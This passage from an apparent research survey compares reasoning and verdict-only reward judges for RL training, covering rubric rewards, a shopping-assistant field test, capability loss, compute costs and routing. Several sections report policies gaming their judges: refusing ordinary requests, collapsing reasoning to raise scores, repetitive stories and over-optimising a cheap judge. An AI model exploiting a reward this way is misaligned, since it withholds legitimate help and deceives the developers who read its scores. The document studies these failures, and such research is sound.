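In both this experiment and the one from Meta and Yale, the most successful judge had learned to reproduce everything that the gold-standard judge writes. gpt-oss-120b writes a long chain of reasoning and a score, while the LitBench judge writes a single letter. Judges that had developed their own reasoning through reinforcement learning did worse in training in both experiments, even when their accuracy was similar or higher. The results seem contradictory at first, but they are what we would expect if closeness to the gold standard mattered more than reasoning.

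Raychev and colleagues discuss the comparison's weaknesses at length. Their two kinds of judge differ in how they were trained as well as in whether they reason, and the gold-standard judge may favor the same outputs as judges of its own kind. When they used a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained against the verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, just over half.

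Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one setting, the policy trained against the verdict-only judge, at its peak, began 94% of its stories with the same line. A reader might like one of these stories but would notice the repetition after ten, whereas the judge compares only two at a time.

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End (2026)* trains a reasoner to write whatever helps a scalar reward model predict people's preferences. It reports that this produces better policies than using a scalar or generative reward model alone.

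### Training with written rubrics

At least one study had people judge a policy after training, and its results are more encouraging. In *Rubric Curriculum RL (2026)*, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair written by Qwen3-4B before training and the other after. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had independently preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on only about 38%. So they were mostly responding to the same differences between the stories, and the improvement did not just reflect one reader's taste.

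Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined three kinds of reward. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and another model wrote small programs to check requirements such as length. During training, a language model marked each response against the rubric, with 1 for a criterion it met, 0.5 for one it partly met and 0 for one it missed. The same model also gave the response an overall score. With s_r for the rubric score, s_c for the share of program checks that the response passes and s_g for the overall score, all between 0 and 1, the reward is

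R = (s_r + s_c + α s_g) / (2 + α)

where α sets the weight of the overall score and shrinks during training. A refusal would fail most of the rubric and probably the length check, so a policy would find it harder to win by refusing, though a model marking the rubric could still be fooled.

Training with this reward raised Qwen3-4B's score on a creative-writing benchmark from 59.4 to 79.8, and the scores of three other models by 2.9 to 7.1 points. These scores don't come from readers, so they can't show whether people would notice the improvement.

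The annotators' preferences suggest that this kind of training can improve stories in ways people notice. But both sets of results compare a model before and after training, so they don't show that the improvement came from using reasoning judges.

### A test with shoppers

The largest test with real users comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning judge built for an assistant that helps people choose products. The judge writes a list of weighted criteria, scores two responses on each criterion and explains the scores. A program then picks the response with the higher weighted total.

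The researchers trained this judge partly on a month of shopping behavior. They traced each purchase back through the searches and comparisons before it and turned those steps into requests to an assistant. The better response fit what the shopper did next. A language model usually created the worse response by introducing a flaw, such as contradicting the product's specifications or ignoring a preference the shopper had shown earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the example judgments and also checked facts during reinforcement learning. The judge received a reward for the right verdict, plus up to a quarter of a point for claims that the evidence supported.

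On 373 decisions labeled by shopping experts, the finished judge was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for a scalar model trained from the same starting model on the same preference pairs. The gap probably overstates the value of reasoning, because the judge also learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments. In a narrower comparison, a smaller model was right 68.6% of the time when it learned to write judgments and 63.3% when it learned only the labels.

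The researchers then used the judge to train the shopping assistant and tested it for 14 days on Taobao, with real shoppers rather than another model. The gains were modest. The share of satisfied users was 2.33 percentage points higher than in the control group (p = 0.008), and the share of conversations that effectively helped the shopper was 1.39 points higher (p = 0.04).

The paper doesn't say which assistant the control group used, which makes the gains hard to interpret. If it was the assistant from before this training, the test shows that training against the judge helped, but not that a judge without reasoning would have helped less. Shoppers may also have liked that the new assistant showed product cards more often and that its slowest responses arrived 18% sooner.

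An offline comparison gives some idea of how much this particular judge mattered. Sun and colleagues at Taobao trained the same assistant against Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they had calibrated to experts' judgments. An automatic evaluator gave the original assistant 0.653, the one trained against Gemini 0.715 and the one trained against the new judge 0.728, so training against Gemini produced most of the improvement seen with the new judge. On how well responses fit the shopper's personal preferences, the two trained assistants scored almost the same, 0.528 and 0.529.

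Shopping is also only partly open-ended. A judge can check a price or a size, and there is a record of whether the shopper bought something. People who ask for a condolence note leave no comparable record of whether it was good.

### Losing what the judge does not reward

Training against a judge can also damage abilities that the judge's comparisons barely cover. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. Their company, Gnani.AI, trained an experimental model for Indian languages against a 26-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The judge was trained mainly on preferences labeled by Google's Gemini Flash, and nobody had compared its verdicts with those of people who speak the languages.

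The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a 235-billion-parameter reasoning judge, although it scored slightly lower on chat. Training against it raised the policy's score by 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and by 8.8 points on a test of general knowledge. The training also improved how well the policy followed instructions in Indian languages.

On another task, copying a short answer from a passage, the policy's scores fell by 24 to 38 points. It usually still found the answer but now gave it in a full sentence, which lowers its score on the benchmark. Many users would not mind the full sentence, and some would prefer it.

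After training, the model usually failed when asked to translate into English. It wrote in English script only 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6% for the earlier model, and often copied the original text instead. The judge may not be the only cause, because the reward also included terms for consistent script, repetition and length.

The length term also caused a problem. The judge saw only the policy's final responses, not its reasoning, so Raj and colleagues tried a bonus for the shortest reasoning. The average reasoning length fell from about 6,000 characters to zero, while the judge's score went up. They eventually penalized only reasoning that exceeded a generous limit.

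Adding checkable tasks seems an obvious way to protect skills that the judge ignores, but the first attempt failed. Raj and colleagues took 30% of the prompts from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and sampled 16 responses to each. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. For a policy that solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability

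p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

At p = 0.95, that is already 44%. Between 35% and 49% of the checkable groups dropped out, while every group scored by the judge remained. As a result, checkable tasks made up only about 20% of what the policy learned from. Choosing problems of medium difficulty would have avoided most of this.

A different repair worked better. As the damaged policy answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the earlier model guided it token by token. This restored 81% of what the policy had lost, including most of its ability to copy short answers and nearly all of its ability to translate, although none of the questions involved either task. The policy also kept all of its gain in general knowledge and about three quarters of its gain in coding. But some abilities that had not needed repair declined slightly, including its ability to follow instructions in English.

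## What does deliberation cost, and when is a cheaper judge enough?

A policy can't learn from a response until something has scored it, so a slow judge slows down every training step. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that mainstream training software runs generation, scoring and updating one after another on the same GPUs. A scalar reward model scores quickly because it only reads each response, while a reasoning judge also generates text, and may generate as much as the policy did.

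### The bill for one training run

The experiment in which a policy learned to refuse ordinary requests also shows what judging can cost. Liu and colleagues used four machines to train each policy and another four to run the reasoning judge, with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs in each machine. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the total was

64 GPUs × 120 hours = 7,680 GPU-hours

and the judge's machines accounted for half of it. With a batch size of 1,024, the judge had to score at least 1.2 million responses in a full run. The 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 982 tokens of reasoning per response, which adds up to more than a billion tokens, and the policy learned only from the scores.

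Training a reasoning judge also takes more compute, roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours against 80 to 160 for a non-reasoning one. The non-reasoning judges needed one or two passes through their training data, at about 80 GPU-hours per pass. The reasoning judges needed two or three passes, followed by 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning at about 640 GPU-hours per 100 steps. Developers train each judge only once, and even 1,500 GPU-hours is well below the 3,840 set aside for judging a single policy. Still, training took enough compute that Liu and colleagues trained no reasoning judge as large as their largest non-reasoning one.

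Pairwise judging takes far more compute. Eight responses require 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the judge must read two responses for each comparison. Training with a pairwise judge took Liu and colleagues roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so they did not try it on a larger scale. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take a month.

Some methods make fewer calls to a pairwise judge. Lai and colleagues compared each response with one response written in advance, which needs only eight calls. Raychev and colleagues sampled two stories per prompt and had the judge compare them in both orders, which takes two calls. They discarded the pair if the two verdicts contradicted each other.

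### What slow grading does to training

On a fixed budget, GPUs that run the judge can't train the policy, so the developer has to accept fewer training steps, fewer responses per prompt or a longer wait. Sampling four responses instead of eight cuts the pairs the judge could compare from 28 to 6. But GRPO scores each response relative to its group's average, which is noisier with four responses than with eight.

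Weng and colleagues timed their training steps with different rewards. Their judges mostly reasoned before giving the rubric and overall scores. The table shows average seconds per step.

| Source of the reward | Writing and scoring responses | Everything else | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no judge | 154 | 159 | 313 | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scoring after all responses are written | 403 | 160 | 563 | 79.9% |
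| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scoring while the policy writes | 291 | 158 | 449 | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, scoring while the policy writes | 179 | 158 | 337 | 7.7% |

Scoring early responses while the policy is still writing later ones saves time, but only up to a point. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which uses a reasoning judge to train image generators, gives the arithmetic. Suppose there are K batches of responses, and each takes a time t_g to generate and t_r to score. Doing everything in sequence takes K(t_g + t_r), and overlapping the two stages saves at most

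(K − 1) × min(t_g, t_r)

The saving is therefore always less than the total time of the faster stage. In Weng and colleagues' first setup with a judge, writing took 156 seconds and scoring took 247. Overlapping them could have saved at most 156 seconds, and it saved 112.

The last row of the table understates the compute used for judging, because the judge ran on 16 GPUs of its own, as many as the policy used. If no other training run was sharing them, each step used more than twice the GPU time of a step with fixed rules. The faster judge was also less accurate, scoring 78.1% on RewardBench 2 against 85.1% for the slower one with the same rubrics and checks.

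Giving the judge its own GPUs can slow training when the total number of GPUs is fixed. In *StageBreaker* (2026), which studies models trained on video, this arrangement made training 20% to 29% slower than running the stages in sequence. The GPUs reserved for scoring were busy for only 36% of each step.

This overlap doesn't change what the policy learns, because all the rewards still arrive before the update. Developers can save more time by updating the policy while older responses are still in progress, but the policy then learns partly from responses that an earlier version wrote. *OPPO* (2025) warns that this can keep training from converging properly. ROLL Flash, the training system described in *Part II* (2025), limits how many versions out of date a response can be.

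Slightly outdated grading rubrics seem to do little harm. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that keeps improving its rubrics during training. Pausing training for each improvement nearly doubled the training time, while letting the rubrics lag changed most benchmark scores by no more than 0.2.

### Reasoning only where it is likely to help

Since reasoning mostly improves verdicts on checkable matters, a judge could skip it elsewhere. *Reasoning Is Not Free* proposes a method called RACER for deciding when. A small neural network, the router, receives a numerical summary of the prompt and both responses. It then chooses whether the judge should reason at length (a = 1) or answer almost at once (a = 0). The researchers train the router to

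maximise E[correct(a)] subject to E[cost(a)] ≤ C

where C is the budget, and a verdict without long reasoning costs 1. If reasoning costs k times as much and the router uses it for a share p of the pairs, the average cost is 1 + p(k − 1).

For Qwen3-4B, k was 3.4 on a set of safety prompts and 11.2 on a set of general instructions. With a budget of 2, the judge could therefore reason about 42% of the safety pairs but only 10% of the others. This variation makes it easy to overspend on unfamiliar data. A router that always used reasoning for 42% of pairs would spend about 2.5 on a third dataset, where k was 4.7. RACER guards against this by preparing for data worse than its training set. When it estimates the cost, it weights each training example in proportion to

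exp((c_i − c̄) / τ)

where c_i is the cost of that example, c̄ is the average cost, and a smaller τ puts more weight on the expensive examples. It also gives extra weight to examples that the judge gets wrong.

On data similar to its training set, RACER matched or beat a judge that always reasoned, at about half the cost. On three outside benchmarks, it was more accurate than choosing at random how to judge each pair. With a budget of 4, it also beat the best of three existing routers by 0.6 to 1.1 points. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.7% when the budget increased from 2 to 3, but did not improve further at 4.

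RACER therefore shows that a developer can often match a reasoning judge's accuracy with less computation. But the benchmarks mix mathematics, code, safety and chat, so the overall results don't show how well routing works on open-ended tasks. When judging condolence notes, for example, a good router might learn to skip reasoning nearly every time.

The tests also used fixed pairs of responses, and training could create new problems. A policy might learn to write responses that the router sends to the quicker mode, if that mode is easier to fool. Pointwise scores could also be hard to compare if responses in the same group were judged in different modes. Choosing the mode once per prompt, before seeing any responses, would avoid both problems but would probably save less computation.

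### Copying the verdicts without the reasoning

A developer could also distill a reasoning judge into a faster one that doesn't have to write out its reasoning each time it scores a response. In *Z-Reward* (2026), a reasoning judge for generated images writes its reasons and then assigns a probability to every possible score. A student model learns to predict those probabilities directly, and its expected score becomes the reward. Similarly, for a recommendation system, *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) replaces the part of a judge that writes text with one that outputs a number, then trains the modified judge to rank responses as the original did.

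Neither tests stories or personal advice, and the experiment by Liu and colleagues is a reason for caution. Their non-reasoning judges had also learned to reproduce scores that a stronger model gave after long reasoning, and policies exploited all of them. Z-Reward's student might do better because it learns the probability of each score rather than a single number, but no one seems to have tested whether that makes a judge of writing harder to exploit.

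### Writing the criteria in advance

With rubrics, part of the deliberation happens before training. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) recommends having an expensive model write the rubrics once and a cheaper judge apply them. Even then, calls to the judge take up most of the training time.

Writing the rubrics takes comparatively little time. Weng and colleagues generated rubrics for 1,865 prompts in about ten minutes with GPT-5, and in about six hours with a large open-weight model on 16 GPUs. Their full reward scored almost as well on RewardBench 2 with the open-weight model's rubrics (84.5%) as with GPT-5's (85.1%).

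Checking the responses takes more computation. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge was called separately for each criterion. Each training run took about 26 hours, most of it spent on judging. Checking eight responses against ten criteria this way would take 80 calls. A judge can instead check all ten criteria in one call, but as the melatonin example showed, judges tend to miss violations when they have many rules to apply.

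*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) helped establish the approach. A model writes criteria for each prompt and labels each one as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. On HealthBench-1k, a medical benchmark, the best method scored up to 28% higher in relative terms than training with simple ratings on a fixed scale. But HealthBench also uses rubrics to grade responses, so some of the gain may come from training on the same kind of checklist. The comparison also doesn't show whether a judge that reasoned for longer would have produced better results with the same compute.

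A policy trained on a fixed checklist is rewarded for meeting the same criteria throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the Claude score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the GPT-4o mini score kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the Claude score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

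Their remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each step. If w_k is the weight of criterion k, s_k is 1 when the response meets it, and m_k is 1 when the criterion counts at this step, the reward is

R = Σ m_k w_k s_k / Σ m_k w_k

At each step, the judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A policy that has learned to put a tidy summary at the top of every answer will no longer be rewarded for it every time. Dropping criteria independently works less well if several are nearly the same. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together as a group, which improved results further.

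Scale Labs, the research group that developed the method, announced it in September 2026 as a fix with virtually no additional cost. In the science runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average Claude score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. In the medical runs, the gain was two points.

However, dropout mostly slowed the decline and hardly raised the peak. Without it, the science policy had reached 67.5% near step 200, so stopping there would have beaten the later scores with dropout by ten points. This suggests using an expensive judge to decide when to stop training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, which makes it too expensive to score every response but affordable for occasional checks. These checks work only if the policy hasn't also learned to fool the expensive judge.

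These comparisons all use the same training judge, so they don't show how a reasoning judge would have done with the same compute. Medical and scientific answers also contain many facts that a judge can check. Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of requests and found that rubrics did not stop policies from exploiting a non-reasoning judge.

### Leaving the checkable parts to a program

A program can check almost instantly whether a note is under 150 words. Weng and colleagues tested how much such checks help a judge that already has a rubric. They took 100 prompts with requirements that a program could check, sampled 16 responses to each, and scored each group of responses ten times. The top-ranked response met all the checkable requirements in 48.0% of cases without the programs and 69.5% with them.

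The programs also made the reward steadier. The same response could score above its group's average in one round and below it in the next, and the programs cut the measured rate of such reversals from 18.6% to 11.8%. A reversal makes training discourage a response it would otherwise have encouraged, so this is a considerable improvement for very little compute.

The code-running judge that Xu and colleagues trained uses more compute, but in principle it can check things that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric. However, its training discourages it from running code on helpfulness and safety prompts, so the tool offers little advantage there. No one seems to have compared a tool-using judge with an ordinary reasoning judge on open-ended tasks at equal compute.

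### More data or a larger judge

The simplest alternative is a scalar model with more and better preference data. Skywork-Reward-V2 is an 8-billion-parameter scalar model whose developers focused on collecting and curating preferences at larger scale. It scores 92.8% on RM-Bench, nine points more than the much larger RM-R1, so RM-R1's advantage over scalar models on that benchmark did not last.

Weng and colleagues also used this model to train a policy, in one of the few direct comparisons with a reasoning judge on writing. The reasoning judge was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on the same prompts and changed only the reward. IFEval tests whether a policy follows instructions that a program can check, and GPT-4.1 grades WritingBench.

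| Reward used in training | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Reasoning judge, overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Reasoning judge, rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Reasoning judge, rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Reasoning judge, rubric, overall score and program checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

On writing, the scalar model beat the reasoning judge's overall score by 5.5 points and came within a point of the full combination. On instruction-following, the scalar model made the policy slightly worse, while every version of the reasoning judge improved it. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning helps most with what a judge can check.

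Weng and colleagues did not equalise the compute used for the two rewards, but the scalar model generates no text, which makes its result on writing tasks more impressive. The grader is again the main weakness, because the two rewards might encourage different ways of getting undeservedly high scores from GPT-4.1.

A scalar model with less data may do much worse. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* trained several kinds of judge from the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same set of about 43,000 prompts, then used each to train a policy for 100 steps. Another language model compared the results. The policy trained with the paper's own method, which combines written reasoning with a scalar score, won 58.5% of comparisons against the policy trained with the scalar model. It won 56.9% against the policy before training, but only 51.5% against the one trained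 with an ordinary reasoning judge. These results suggest, indirectly, that the ordinary reasoning judge improved the policy and the scalar model made it slightly worse. The comparisons cover mathematics, code and safety as well as conversation, and come from a single training run for each judge. The paper does not report matching the judges' compute.

Developers can also use the compute for a larger judge that still gives only a verdict. In the creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, policies improved as these judges grew, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. In a formula fitted to their results, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Verdict-only judges led reasoning judges of equal size by an average of 107 Elo points, so adding reasoning lowered quality by nearly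 as much as halving the judge's size.

Raychev and colleagues point out that they did not match the compute of the two kinds of judge, but a rough comparison is possible. A model's compute is approximately proportional to its size times the number of tokens it reads and writes. If two stories take up 2,000 tokens, a 14-billion-parameter judge that reads them and answers with one letter uses about as much compute as an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads them and writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning (14 × 2,000 = 8 × 3,500). The reasoning judge would still take longer, because models write more slowly than they read.

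A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,719 when trained with the larger verdict-only judge, against 1,507 with the smaller reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated policy would win about 77% of comparisons. But the gold-standard judge's possible bias towards verdict-only judges could also affect this result. Human readers comparing the two policies' stories could settle whether the larger judge was the better use of the compute.
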